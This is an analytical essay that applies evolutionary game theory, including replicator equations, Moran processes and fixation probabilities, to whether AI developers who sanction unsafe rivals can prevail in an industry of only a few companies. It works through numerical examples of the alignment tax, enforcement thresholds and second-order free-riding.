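# Punishing unsafe AI developers when there are only a few: what finite-population models show

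## The replicator result and the argument from it to AI developers

Evolutionary game theory studies mathematically how ways of behaving spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on how common the others are. The field began in biology, and *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) traces it to a 1973 paper in which Maynard Smith and Price explained why animals of the same species seldom fight each other to the death. Researchers have since used it mainly to study cooperation, meaning behaviour that benefits others at some disadvantage to the individual, and some have applied it to companies that build artificial intelligence.

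Safety work in AI is like cooperation in this sense. A company that holds back a dangerous system, or makes it safer at some loss of performance, bears the loss alone, while everyone benefits, including its less careful rivals. The theory offers punishment as one remedy. Careful companies can persist if enough of them also impose losses on careless ones. However, the usual proof assumes an infinite population, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. Whether the result applies to such a small group depends on the proof's assumptions.

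### The alignment tax as a selective disadvantage

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it does what the people responsible for it intend. Aligning a system usually takes extra resources or lowers its performance, and researchers call this the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra money, developer time, computing power and lost performance compared with an unaligned alternative. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system. At the other extreme, a system can't be aligned without losing all of its performance.

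*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post written when OpenAI's first instruction-following models were new, separates the finished system's loss of performance from the cost of developing it and the delay before its release. The post also converts lost performance into computing power. If an aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it needs twice the computation, a tax of 100 percent. The post roughly estimates that developing InstructGPT, the first of those models, cost between 5 and 20 percent of what its predecessor, GPT-3, had cost. It argues that even a 10 percent loss of performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can move to a rival whose equally capable model has no such loss. It concludes that companies cannot sustain a large tax unless somebody enforces alignment standards on all of them.

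The size of the tax is unsettled, partly because researchers measure different things. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's score on general tests after safety training, and on that definition a developer can shrink the tax by training less for safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing a safety target and measuring the capability lost in reaching it. The tax can also be negative. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that in early human evaluations, people preferred an InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that the evidence does not justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

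Where the tax is zero or negative, the careful company does at least as well as its rivals, so punishment is unnecessary. The argument about enforcement concerns the disadvantages that remain, namely refused business, postponed releases and slower research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a fear among American laboratories and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China, a kind of loss that benchmark scores would not show.

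A behaviour that burdens some players but not their rivals is a selective disadvantage, so it declines if success decides which behaviours spread. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that competition may weaken human safety measures and leave the surviving designs to natural selection. Lo and Zhao (2026) formalised a related idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, an aligned AI system spends some of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on its own replication. If people then support all lines of AI systems equally, the aligned line has helped its competitors at its own expense, and selection works against it. Only a response aimed specifically at aligned systems can reverse this. The players in the model are lines of AI systems, but the point also applies to companies,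 since it depends only on who gives up resources and who benefits.

The alignment tax, τ, is the payoff a developer gives up by accepting safety constraints. An unconstrained developer does not incur this loss. A complier loses τ but sanctions nobody. An enforcer also loses τ, and gives up further payoff to sanction unconstrained rivals, for example by shutting them out of shared research or lobbying for fines against them.

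### The replicator equation

The equation that links payoffs to the spread of strategies is short. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ for the payoff of that strategy, and f̄ for the average payoff across the whole population. Then the share changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, at a rate proportional to the difference. A strategy that nobody uses stays at zero, however well it would do. Tarnita and Traulsen call the equation the most widely used in the field half a century after its introduction, and say it set the field's baseline expectations for large, well-mixed populations, in which everybody is equally likely to deal with everybody else. The equation is deterministic, so the same starting shares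 always lead to the same outcome. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, add that population size is "implicitly assumed to be infinite".

The equation also assumes that differences in success come only from the game's payoffs. Tarnita and Traulsen show that a strategy that loses in the game can survive if those who use it grow faster for unrelated reasons. A careful AI company could survive this way if it had cheaper chips than its rivals. In the example below, developers differ only in their safety policies.

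Modellers already apply the replicator equation to AI governance. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats the creators and users of AI systems as infinitely large populations, though it also analyses finite ones. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) uses replicator equations for AI enterprises, users and government regulators. An infinite population is a natural idealisation for users, but a strange one for governments and almost as strange for the makers of the most advanced systems.

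### The threshold for enforcement

Take an unlimited population of developers in which a share x are enforcers and the rest, 1 − x, are unconstrained. Two more quantities are needed. The sanction σ is the loss to an unconstrained developer when all its rivals are enforcers, and κ is the cost to an enforcer when all its rivals are unconstrained. Both scale with the share of such rivals, so the payoffs are

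enforcer: −τ − κ(1 − x)

unconstrained developer: −σx.

The enforcer always pays the tax, and its bill for sanctioning falls as there are fewer rivals to sanction. The unconstrained developer pays nothing of its own accord but suffers more the more enforcers there are. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the enforcer's advantage:

(σ + κ)x − (τ + κ).

With only two strategies in play, the replicator equation becomes x(1 − x) multiplied by this advantage, so enforcers spread when the advantage is positive and decline when it is negative. It is zero at the threshold share

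x* = (τ + κ)/(σ + κ).

With τ = 1, κ = 0.5 and σ = 4, the threshold is 1.5/4.5, or one third. These values keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for real companies.

| Share of enforcers | Enforcer earns | Unconstrained developer earns | Enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.45 | −0.40 | decline |
| 33⅓% | −1.33 | −1.33 | hold steady |
| 60% | −1.20 | −2.40 | spread |
| 90% | −1.05 | −3.60 | spread |

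Both ends are therefore stable. When nearly everyone enforces, a developer that drops its constraints saves the tax of 1 but loses almost 4 in sanctions, so the deviation dies out. When nearly everyone is unconstrained, a lone enforcer loses 1.5 (the tax plus the full cost of sanctioning) while its rivals lose almost nothing to sanctions, so enforcement dies out. The threshold is an unstable equilibrium, and any small change there moves the population toward one end or the other. This makes the system bistable, meaning that the end it reaches depends on where it starts.

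Changing the numbers moves the threshold, but enforcement still has trouble getting started. If the sanction doubles to 8, x* falls to about 18 percent, and if sanctioning instead costs nothing, x* falls to 25 percent. But no sanction is severe enough to help enforcers that are so rare they can punish only a negligible share of their rivals, so enforcement cannot invade as long as τ + κ is positive. For any share of enforcers to persist, σ must also exceed τ, because otherwise an unconstrained developer does at least as well even when surrounded by enforcers.

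These payoffs do not include the benefit of safety. A population of enforcers earns −1 each and an unconstrained population earns 0, so enforcement looks purely harmful. Suppose instead that safe development is worth 2x to every developer, careful or not. A population of enforcers would then earn +1 each, more than an unconstrained one. The threshold would still be one third, because a benefit that everyone receives equally cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other. This is Lo and Zhao's point about shared gains again, and it means that agreement among developers on the value of safety does not by itself change the equation.

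The pattern does not depend on the details of this example. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, reach the same threshold from a public goods game, in which players may pay into a common pool that is multiplied by some factor and then shared equally among everyone. Contributors also fine those who paid nothing. In one of their cases, the net cost of contributing is 0.2, fining everyone else in the group costs 0.4, and the full fine is 3.2. The formula for x* then gives 0.6/3.6, or one sixth, the value they report. Their groups have five members, but the model does not describe a five-company industry, because each group is drawn at random from an unlimited population and strategies spread through that whole population. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, likewise find that a rare punisher cannot invade a population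 of defectors, while a large enough share of punishers can resist them.

### Why compliers undercut enforcers

So far every careful developer has also been an enforcer. Suppose now that some of them are compliers instead. If e is the share of enforcers and u is the share of unconstrained developers, an enforcer earns −τ − κu, a complier earns −τ, and an unconstrained developer earns −σe. A complier avoids the cost of sanctioning, κu, so it earns more than an enforcer as long as any unconstrained developers remain.

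Suppose that half of the population are enforcers, a fifth compliers and three tenths unconstrained. Enforcers earn −1.15, compliers −1 and unconstrained developers −2. The sanctions are working, in that carelessness pays worst, yet compliers do best of all. They owe their lead over the unconstrained developers entirely to sanctions that somebody else paid for. Biologists and economists call this second-order free-riding: enjoying the effects of others' enforcement without contributing to it. (First-order free-riding is the familiar kind, in which a developer enjoys the benefits of others' safety work and does none itself.)

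Under the replicator equation, the ratio of enforcers to compliers shrinks at the rate κu. In the population just described, this rate starts at 0.15, or 15 percent per unit of time. It falls as unconstrained developers disappear and reaches zero when none are left, because enforcers then have nobody to sanction and earn exactly what compliers earn. The ratio never rises, and Sasaki and Uchida show that repeated small intrusions of defectors can gradually reduce the share of punishers until defection returns.

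Second-order free-riding remains a problem when an institution does the punishing. In the model from *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), punishment becomes unsustainable if even a tiny fraction of players cooperate without funding it, although under suitable conditions it survives with defectors on up to half of the sites. Lo and Zhao find a similar problem among the humans in their model. Selectively rewarding aligned AI systems takes effort, but everyone shares the resulting alignment, so selection favours people who leave the effort to others. The one-third threshold is therefore a result only for populations of enforcers and unconstrained developers, without compliers.

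### The argument for AI developers

To get from the replicator result to a conclusion about AI companies, one needs an argument of roughly this form.

Premise 1: The population of developers is large enough for chance to average out.

Premise 2: One developer's action does not noticeably change any other developer's payoff.

Premise 3: Strategies spread because developers copy those who succeed.

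Premise 4: No developer anticipates how others will respond to what it does.

Enforcement takes over if the share of enforcers exceeds the threshold x*, and disappears if the share is below it.

A modeller who applies the replicator equation to the AI industry assumes all four premises, even without stating them. Few people would assert all four explicitly, and each is doubtful in an industry of about five developers.

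*Discrete Event Population Updates* (Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton, 2026) compares the replicator equation with the Moran process, which models a population of fixed size. At each step of the Moran process, one member is picked at random, with fitter members more likely to be picked, and its strategy replaces another member's. The process converges to the replicator equation as the population grows towards infinity. In a finite population, chance also affects the outcome, so the fitter strategy is more likely to win but not certain to. The natural measure is therefore the fixation probability, the chance that a strategy started by one player ends up used by all. Among five developers, the share of enforcers can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. A threshold of one third falls between one enforcer and two, so one developer changing its policy, for any reason, can move the whole industry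 across it.

The idea that no developer noticeably affects another also comes from assuming a large population. In an infinite population, one enforcer spreads its sanctions over so many rivals that the effect on each is negligible. With five developers, each makes up a quarter of every other's competition. In the example, a single enforcer lowers every unconstrained rival's payoff by σ/4 = 1, which equals the alignment tax.

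In biology, copying means that successful animals leave more offspring like themselves. Among people, it can plausibly mean imitating those who do well, which is how Sasaki and Uchida interpret their replicator equation. An AI company may well imitate a successful rival, but it may also work out what it would itself earn under a different policy, which is feasible with only four rivals to consider.

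The assumption that nobody anticipates how others will respond may be the least plausible one for companies. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes two functions of punishment: it can lower the relative success of free-riders, and it can induce them to cooperate. The argument above includes only the first, since sanctioned developers lose ground but never change course to avoid the next sanction. In *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts 2013), punished defectors do change course, and punishment can then spread even when it starts out rare. AI companies already discuss how they would respond to each other. Anthropic, in an essay quoted by Lawfare, wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause its development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

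## Chance and selection when there are only five developers

When only one of five developers enforces, one more enforcer is enough to cross the threshold. The replicator equation still predicts with certainty that enforcement disappears, because it assumes that chance averages out (premise 1), which rules out a second developer adopting enforcement by luck. Finite-population models include such chance events and give the probability that enough of them occur to cross the threshold.

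### Two models of a small population

In the Moran process, a member's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, while every member is equally likely to be replaced. Fitness has to be positive, so the payoffs in the enforcement example, which are all zero or negative, can't be used directly as fitness. One solution, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008) describe in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, is to make fitness an exponential function of payoff, e^(βπ), which is positive for any payoff π.

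Pairwise comparison replaces birth and death with imitation, which makes it the more natural model for companies. Each step draws two developers at random. One of them compares its own payoff, π₁, with the other's, π₂, and copies the other's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π₂ − π₁))).

With one enforcer among five developers, the enforcer earns −1.5 and each unconstrained developer earns −1. At β = 1, an unconstrained developer that compares itself with the enforcer copies it with probability 0.38, while an enforcer that compares itself with an unconstrained developer copies it with probability 0.62. Developers therefore copy the less successful policy fairly often, though less often than the more successful one.

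The parameter β is the selection intensity. At β = 0, a developer copies a rival with probability 0.5 regardless of payoffs. As β grows without limit, developers always copy a better earner and never a worse one. At β = 1, a developer copies a rival that earns one unit more (the size of the alignment tax in the example) with probability 0.73. The value β = 1 is chosen for convenience, not estimated. β can be low even when developers are sensible. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* points out that the game may be only one of many factors behind success, and this is certainly true of a company's safety policy. The paper also notes that selection intensity changes only the speed of events in an infinite population but can change the outcome in a finite one.

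Values of β from different papers are not directly comparable. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, add up a player's payoffs over all its rivals, while the example here averages them. Their β must be multiplied by N − 1 to match the one used here, or by 99 for a hundred developers. They also show that under pairwise comparison in a large population, the share x of a strategy follows a deterministic path plus random noise of size √(x(1 − x)/N). The noise vanishes as N grows, and under weak selection the remaining path is the one given by the replicator equation. At any given share, the noise is about four and a half times as large with five developers as with a hundred.

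### The fixation probability

If developers change policy only by copying one another, a finite population eventually ends up with everyone using the same policy. The fixation probability ρ is the chance that a policy used at first by only one developer spreads to all of them.

Let i be the number of enforcers among N developers, and Δ(i) the amount by which an enforcer then outearns an unconstrained developer. Each developer has N − 1 rivals, so

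Δ(i) = σi/(N − 1) − τ − κ(N − i)/(N − 1).

Write φ(i) for the chance that enforcement eventually takes over when there are i enforcers. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. The number of enforcers changes only when the two developers drawn have different policies, and either of them is equally likely to be the one that might switch. Dividing the probability of losing an enforcer by the probability of gaining one gives e^(−βΔ(i)). Since φ(i) is a weighted average of the chances one step down and one step up, it follows that

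φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = e^(−βΔ(i)) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)].

Each additional enforcer thus improves the chance of takeover by the previous improvement times e^(−βΔ(i)). The first improvement, from no enforcers to one, is ρ itself. All N improvements must add up to 1, because they lead from impossibility to certainty. Solving for ρ gives

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(−β × [Δ(1) + … + Δ(k)])), with k running from 1 to N − 1.

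Traulsen and Hauert derive the general version of this formula, which holds for any process in which one member changes at a time. The Moran process with exponential fitness has the same ratio of losses to gains, and therefore the same fixation probability. If payoffs make no difference, every exponential equals 1 and ρ = 1/N, which is the neutral benchmark. Among five developers, a policy with no merits or drawbacks has a 20 percent chance of taking over. For one unconstrained developer among enforcers, the fixation probability is ρ multiplied by the last term of the sum, exp(−β × [Δ(1) + … + Δ(N − 1)]).

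### Five developers and a hundred

With τ = 1, κ = 0.5, σ = 4 and five developers, the enforcers' advantage is −0.5 when there is one of them, then 0.625, 1.75 and 2.875. The running totals are −0.5, 0.125, 1.875 and 4.75. At β = 1 the four exponentials are 1.649, 0.882, 0.153 and 0.009, so

ρ = 1/3.693 ≈ 0.27.

A lone enforcer takes over the industry 27 percent of the time, although it earns less than every rival at first. A lone unconstrained developer among four enforcers takes over 0.23 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for larger industries.

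| Developers | Unfavourable steps | One enforcer takes over | Neutral benchmark | One unconstrained developer takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.052 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.0030 | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50 | 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| 100 | 33 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

Enforcement needs luck to get through each unfavourable step, meaning a gain of one enforcer while enforcers still earn less than unconstrained developers. With five developers, the only such step is from one enforcer to two. The probability that the next change is another developer copying the first enforcer is 0.38. Once there are two enforcers, they earn more than unconstrained developers, and enforcement takes over with probability 0.72. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.27 again. With a hundred developers, the number of enforcers has to rise from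 1 to 34 while they still earn less, and each failed step makes the next more difficult. The chance of this is about three in a trillion.

A single enforcer is 20 percent of five developers but only 1 percent of a hundred, so comparing equal shares means starting with 20 enforcers out of a hundred. Enforcement then takes over with probability 0.0026, about a hundredth of the probability when starting with one enforcer out of five. The replicator equation is therefore a good approximation for a hundred developers but not for five.

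Chance can also make enforcers fail. When two of the five developers are enforcers, they fail 28 percent of the time in the finite model, even though they are above the threshold and the replicator equation predicts that they win. With three enforcers, the failure rate falls to about 4 percent.

The 27 percent figure is only modestly above the 20 percent chance that a neutral policy would have. Part of the difference comes from payoffs rather than chance, since one enforcer's sanctions weigh more heavily on each rival when there are only four of them. With the payoffs from the infinite population, at enforcer shares of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, ρ falls to 0.22. On these numbers, a lone enforcer has a real chance in a small industry mainly because any policy would have one there.

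The result also depends on β. For five developers, ρ is 0.20 when β is zero, peaks at about 0.275 near β = 0.75, falls back to 0.20 near β = 2.35, and is only 0.07 at β = 5. A little selection helps the enforcer because its large advantages when there are two, three or four enforcers outweigh its small disadvantage when there is one. Strong selection hurts it because developers hardly ever copy a policy that is losing, so a lone enforcer rarely gets its first follower. Traulsen and colleagues find a corresponding pattern in a population of twenty playing a game with a similar threshold. As selection intensifies, the change from almost certain failure to almost certain success becomes sharper around the threshold. If AI companies responded very precisely to differences in payoff, five of them would behave much like an infinite population.

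### The one-third law

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, found the one-third law, which applies when each of two strategies is the best reply to itself, as enforcing and being unconstrained are in the example. If selection is weak and the population is large, a strategy that starts with a single player takes over with a probability above the neutral benchmark of 1/N when its threshold share x* is below one third. The probability is below 1/N when x* is above one third.

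In terms of payoffs, the condition is a + 2b > c + 2d, where an enforcer earns a against another enforcer and b against an unconstrained developer, and an unconstrained developer earns c against an enforcer and d against another unconstrained developer. In the example, a = −1, b = −1.5, c = −4 and d = 0, so both sides equal −4. The threshold is therefore exactly one third, and the law, as stated, is inconclusive.

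For a given population size, Nowak and colleagues also give an exact condition under weak selection:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

The advantage Δ(i) appears in every running total from the i-th onward, so under weak selection it counts N − i times. This gives more weight to the advantage when enforcers are few. With these weights, the average number of enforcers is (N + 1)/3. Since Δ(i) changes by the same amount with each extra enforcer, the inequality holds exactly when enforcers earn more than unconstrained developers at (N + 1)/3 enforcers. In a large population, that is about one third of the developers, which explains the number one third. Among five developers, it is two enforcers, who are ahead by 0.625, so the condition holds.

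The inequality holds for any number of developers N, because its left side always exceeds its right by 7.5. This difference becomes negligible relative to the other terms as N grows, so the one-third law gives a tie. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, prove that selection favours the newcomer in such a tie if b > c, which is true here because b = −1.5 and c = −4. Sufficiently weak selection therefore favours a lone enforcer in an industry of any size, including one with a hundred developers.

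The one-third law doesn't contradict the figure of three in a trillion, because it requires weak selection and so doesn't apply to a hundred developers at β = 1. At N = 100, selection is weak enough only when β is below about 0.003, whereas for five developers the limit is 2.35. The limit depends on the disadvantage accumulated along the path. With a hundred developers at β = 1, this reaches 24, so the largest exponential in the formula is about thirty billion. The weak-selection approximation for the example, ρ ≈ (1 + 1.25β)/N, gives 0.0225, which is too high by a factor of several billion. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* makes the requirement explicit by assuming that selection intensity multiplied by population size goes to zero.

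Sample and Allen show that the order of the two approximations can determine whether a lone enforcer beats the neutral benchmark. It does if selection becomes weak first and the population then becomes large. If the population becomes large first, the enforcer's fixation probability goes to zero, because a rare enforcer earns less than the developers around it (b < d), and it stays at zero when selection then becomes weak. The order doesn't affect which of the two policies has the higher fixation probability. Enforcement does whenever a + b exceeds c + d, or equivalently when x* is below one half, as is the case here. At N = 5 and β = 1, its fixation probability is higher by a factor of about 116. At N = 100 the factor is around 10³³, but a lone enforcer's own chance is so small that an unconstrained industry would in practice stay unconstrained.

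*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) shows the same limitation in a game with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, using the payoffs directly as fitness in a Moran process. The threshold is two ninths, which is below one third, yet strategy A beats the neutral benchmark only in populations of 10 to 76. In larger populations, selection is too strong for the one-third law to hold.

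None of these methods are needed for an industry of five. When N = 5, the formula for ρ has only four exponentials, so one can calculate it directly for any plausible β. García and Traulsen remark that weak selection, rare mutation and very large populations often have no direct relevance to the real world, and that theorists use these limits because they allow general statements.

### Stability in a finite population

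In an infinite population, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers using another strategy earns less than the residents. Both enforcement and its absence pass this test in the example. Nowak and colleagues argue that a finite population needs a stricter definition with two conditions. A single newcomer must have a lower payoff than the residents, so that selection opposes invasion, and its fixation probability must be below 1/N, so that selection opposes replacement. For the residents to be stable under weak selection, the conditions are

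b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2)

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

An industry of five unconstrained developers meets the first condition, since −6 is less than −4, but fails the second. It also fails the second at β = 1, where an enforcer's fixation probability is 0.27, above the threshold of 0.20. The industry is therefore not stable in the finite-population sense, even though no developer could gain by becoming the first enforcer. An industry of five enforcers is stable, because a lone defector earns 2.875 less than its rivals and has a fixation probability of 0.0023. With a hundred developers at β = 1, both industries are stable, which matches the conclusion from the replicator equation.

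At N = 5, selection opposes a newcomer's initial spread but favours its eventual takeover. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* proves that biologically sensible cases of this combination exist for every finite population size, so it is not peculiar to the numbers chosen here. Taylor and colleagues count eight possible patterns of invasion and replacement between two strategies in a finite population, compared with three in an infinite one. The same game can show several of the eight patterns as the population grows.

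Selection can "favour" a change that is still unlikely, since the definition only compares selection with pure chance. For example, an unconstrained industry in which a lone enforcer fails 73 percent of the time counts as unstable, because the enforcer would fail 80 percent of the time under pure chance.

### Whether more developers always make takeover harder

In the example, each additional developer lowers a lone enforcer's chance of taking over. Nowak and colleagues found a less simple pattern when they studied tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, in a population that always defects. They multiplied ρ by N to compare it with the neutral benchmark. The product first rises with population size and then falls, so tit-for-tat does best relative to that benchmark in populations of intermediate size. In a very small population, helping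 a competitor is a serious disadvantage, and in a very large one, selection against the rare strategy is too strong. With their payoffs, weak selection favours tit-for-tat among three players only if each pair meets for more than 10.5 rounds on average. This threshold falls to 6.75 rounds for four players and 3 for a large population.

Nρ can rise with population size even while ρ falls, because the neutral chance 1/N is also falling. In *More can be better*, Pires and Broom (2022) calculated ρ, a single newcomer's fixation probability, in the Moran process for different population sizes. They sorted games between two strategies into 24 cases by the order of the four payoffs. In nine cases, they proved that ρ always falls as the population grows. In three more, they saw only falls in extensive tests. In the other twelve, they found games where ρ rises over some range of population sizes,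 sometimes from the smallest population onward.

One of their games is a stag hunt, in which hunting stag earns a high payoff only if others do it too. The payoffs are a = 13, b = 0.5, c = 3 and d = 1. A lone stag hunter takes over a population of two with probability 0.143 and a population of three with probability 0.148. The third player gives the stag hunter another rival to convert, but it also lowers the first rival's payoff. With two players, the hare hunter always meets the stag hunter and earns 3, while with three, each hare hunter meets the other half of the time and earns 2 on average.

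Enforcement works the other way round. An unconstrained developer loses by meeting an enforcer, so adding another unconstrained developer dilutes the sanctions and makes the existing ones more successful. The enforcer then has more rivals to convert, and each is harder to convert. Pires and Broom prove that fixation probability always falls as the population grows for nine orders of payoffs, including the one in the example, d > a > b > c. Their proof concerns the Moran process with payoffs as fitness, but the probability also falls under pairwise comparison at β = 1, from 0.40 with four developers to 0.27 with five, 0.19 with six and 0.13 with seven. The last figure is below the neutral benchmark of 0.14, so two more unconstrained competitors would remove the advantage that enforcement has in the five-developer industry.

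All these calculations also assume a fixed number of developers, but in an industry of five, a single merger or new entrant changes that number by a fifth. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that there may be no equivalent of the one-third law when population size fluctuates.

### Fixation in an industry that can change its mind

In the models, a population that reaches fixation, with every developer following the same policy, stays that way forever. *On the Stochastic Evolution of Finite Populations* (Chalub and Souza, 2016) makes clear that this is only because the models leave out mutation, which for companies means adopting a policy that no rival currently uses. A real developer can do that whenever it likes. Fixation would therefore not be a meaningful idea for five companies if it meant that enforcement had won for good.

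A more modest use of the fixation probability is to estimate how many attempts a change takes. If one developer in an unconstrained industry of five occasionally tries enforcement, with β = 1 it takes about four attempts on average before one spreads to everybody. In an industry of enforcers, it takes about 430 attempts to abandon enforcement before one succeeds. With a hundred developers, establishing enforcement would take several hundred billion attempts. In this sense, fixation is a period of unanimity that may end, and the two probabilities determine how long each kind of period tends to last. Traulsen and Hauert use the ratio of these probabilities to tell in which state a population spends more time when mutations are rare. In the example this would be enforcement by a wide margin, provided there are no compliers to undermine it.

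The model also allows reversals before all developers have the same policy, as long as they come from comparisons with rivals. Most attempts at enforcement end in such a reversal. The model excludes a developer changing its policy for reasons of its own while an earlier change is still spreading. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* states the assumption that mutation is rare enough for each new strategy to die out or take over before the next one arrives.

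Whether that is reasonable depends on how long an attempt lasts. For five developers at β = 1, an attempt at enforcement takes about 10 comparisons on average to succeed or fail, and successful attempts take about 19. If each developer compared itself with a rival once a quarter, a successful attempt would take about a year. If the chance of an arbitrary policy change is 1 percent at each comparison, such a change interrupts about 9 percent of attempts, and the fixation probability remains a good guide. If the chance is 10 percent, it interrupts about half of them, and the fixation probability is no longer a good guide. A new chief executive, a change of government or a serious accident could each cause such a change, so an industry in turmoil might well be closer to the 10 percent case.

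A common shock would also break the assumption that developers change one at a time. Chalub and Souza show that under this assumption, starting with more enforcers always improves the chance that enforcers take over. In the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces the whole population at once, more initial enforcers may not help when payoffs depend on interactions among three or more players. Five companies that all revise their policies after the same accident are closer to the Wright–Fisher process than to pairwise comparison.

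When policy changes are frequent, a better measure is how common each policy is on average over a long period. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) compare two strategies this way in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*. This measure still makes sense when developers rarely agree, because it doesn't require them all to follow the same policy at any point.

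## Why harming rivals pays when rivals are few

A lone enforcer among five developers has a 27 percent chance of taking over, compared with 20 percent by luck alone. Most of the difference arises because its sanctions carry more weight when it has only four rivals. The replicator equation leaves out this effect because it assumes that one developer's action doesn't noticeably change any other developer's payoff (premise 2). Under that assumption, a developer can get ahead only by earning more, but in a small industry it can also do so by making its rivals earn less. This gain in relative standing is called the spite effect, and it shrinks as the population grows.

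In an industry of three developers with one enforcer, the enforcer earns −1.5. Each unconstrained developer has two rivals, one of them the enforcer, so it loses half of σ and earns −2. Enforcing lowers the enforcer's own payoff, but it still earns more than either rival.

The enforcer in the industry of three is ahead even if both rivals carry on as before. Altruistic punishment and deterrence, by contrast, depend on somebody changing their behaviour. An altruistic punisher ends up behind those who don't punish, while others benefit from the cooperation it brings about. A punisher that deters gains later, when its target behaves better to avoid another sanction.

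### Hamilton's negative relatedness

The biologist W. D. Hamilton at first thought that natural selection could not favour harming others at no benefit to oneself. He changed his mind after discussions with George Price, Foster and colleagues (2001) recount, and published the argument in 1970. It starts from Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours a behaviour when

−C + RB > 0.

C is the actor's loss of fitness and B is the recipient's gain. R is their relatedness, roughly how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to share the actor's genes. The rule is best known for explaining why animals help their kin. Harm makes B negative, so harm that also lowers the actor's fitness can satisfy the rule only if R is negative too.

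Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, explain how relatedness to a random stranger can be negative. Hamilton measured it against the whole population, including the actor. On that measure, average relatedness is zero and the actor's relatedness to itself is 1. The other N − 1 members must therefore add up to −1, which makes the relatedness to each of them −1/(N − 1). An actor that gives up c to inflict a loss of h on a random member then satisfies the rule when

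h/(N − 1) > c.

Harming a rival pays only if the harm is more than four times the cost of inflicting it in a group of five, or more than 99 times the cost in a group of a hundred.

Patel and colleagues accept this condition but deny that the behaviour is spite. They measure fitness by the number of offspring that survive to adulthood, and places for survivors are limited. Harming others frees some of those places, and part of the benefit goes to the actor's own offspring. Once they count this benefit, indiscriminate harm spreads only when the actor itself gains from it, so they call it selfish. They argue that true spite requires the actor to harm individuals less related to it than those it leaves unharmed. West and Gardner, in *Altruism, spite, and greenbeards*, likewise reserve the word "spite" for harm that lowers the actor's own relative fitness.

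Patel and colleagues' main example is an animal that holds more land than it needs. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (Knowlton and Parker, 1979) treated this as spite. Patel and colleagues reworked the model and got the same stable territory size, 1/(aN), where a is the loss in offspring from each extra unit of land and N is the population size. Halving the population therefore doubles the territory. The dispute is about what to call the behaviour, not about when it spreads. When applied to companies, the term "spite effect" should not suggest malice, because a developer that gives up payoff but gains in rank is pursuing its own success, if success means rank.

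### The condition for a lone enforcer

Game theorists reached the same result without referring to genes. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could earn more by changing only its own action, so the test compares a player's payoff before and after a change. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended evolutionary stability to finite populations by comparing a newcomer's payoff with the residents' payoffs after the newcomer arrives. The two tests give the same result in an infinite population, because one newcomer doesn't change the residents' payoffs. In a finite population, a newcomer can pass Schaffer's test even if it earns less than before, provided the residents lose more. A stable player therefore acts partly to reduce its competitors' payoffs, and Schaffer shows that it does so more strongly in smaller populations.

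For a lone enforcer, the comparison takes one line. The enforcer earns −τ − κ, and each of its N − 1 rivals earns −σ/(N − 1), so it outperforms them when

σ > (N − 1)(τ + κ).

This is Hamilton's condition again, with σ as the total harm and τ + κ as the cost.

| Developers | Lone enforcer earns | Each rival earns | Sanction needed to get ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | −4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −2 | 3 |
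| 4 | −1.5 | −1.33 | 4.5 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −1 | 6 |
| 100 | −1.5 | −0.04 | 148.5 |

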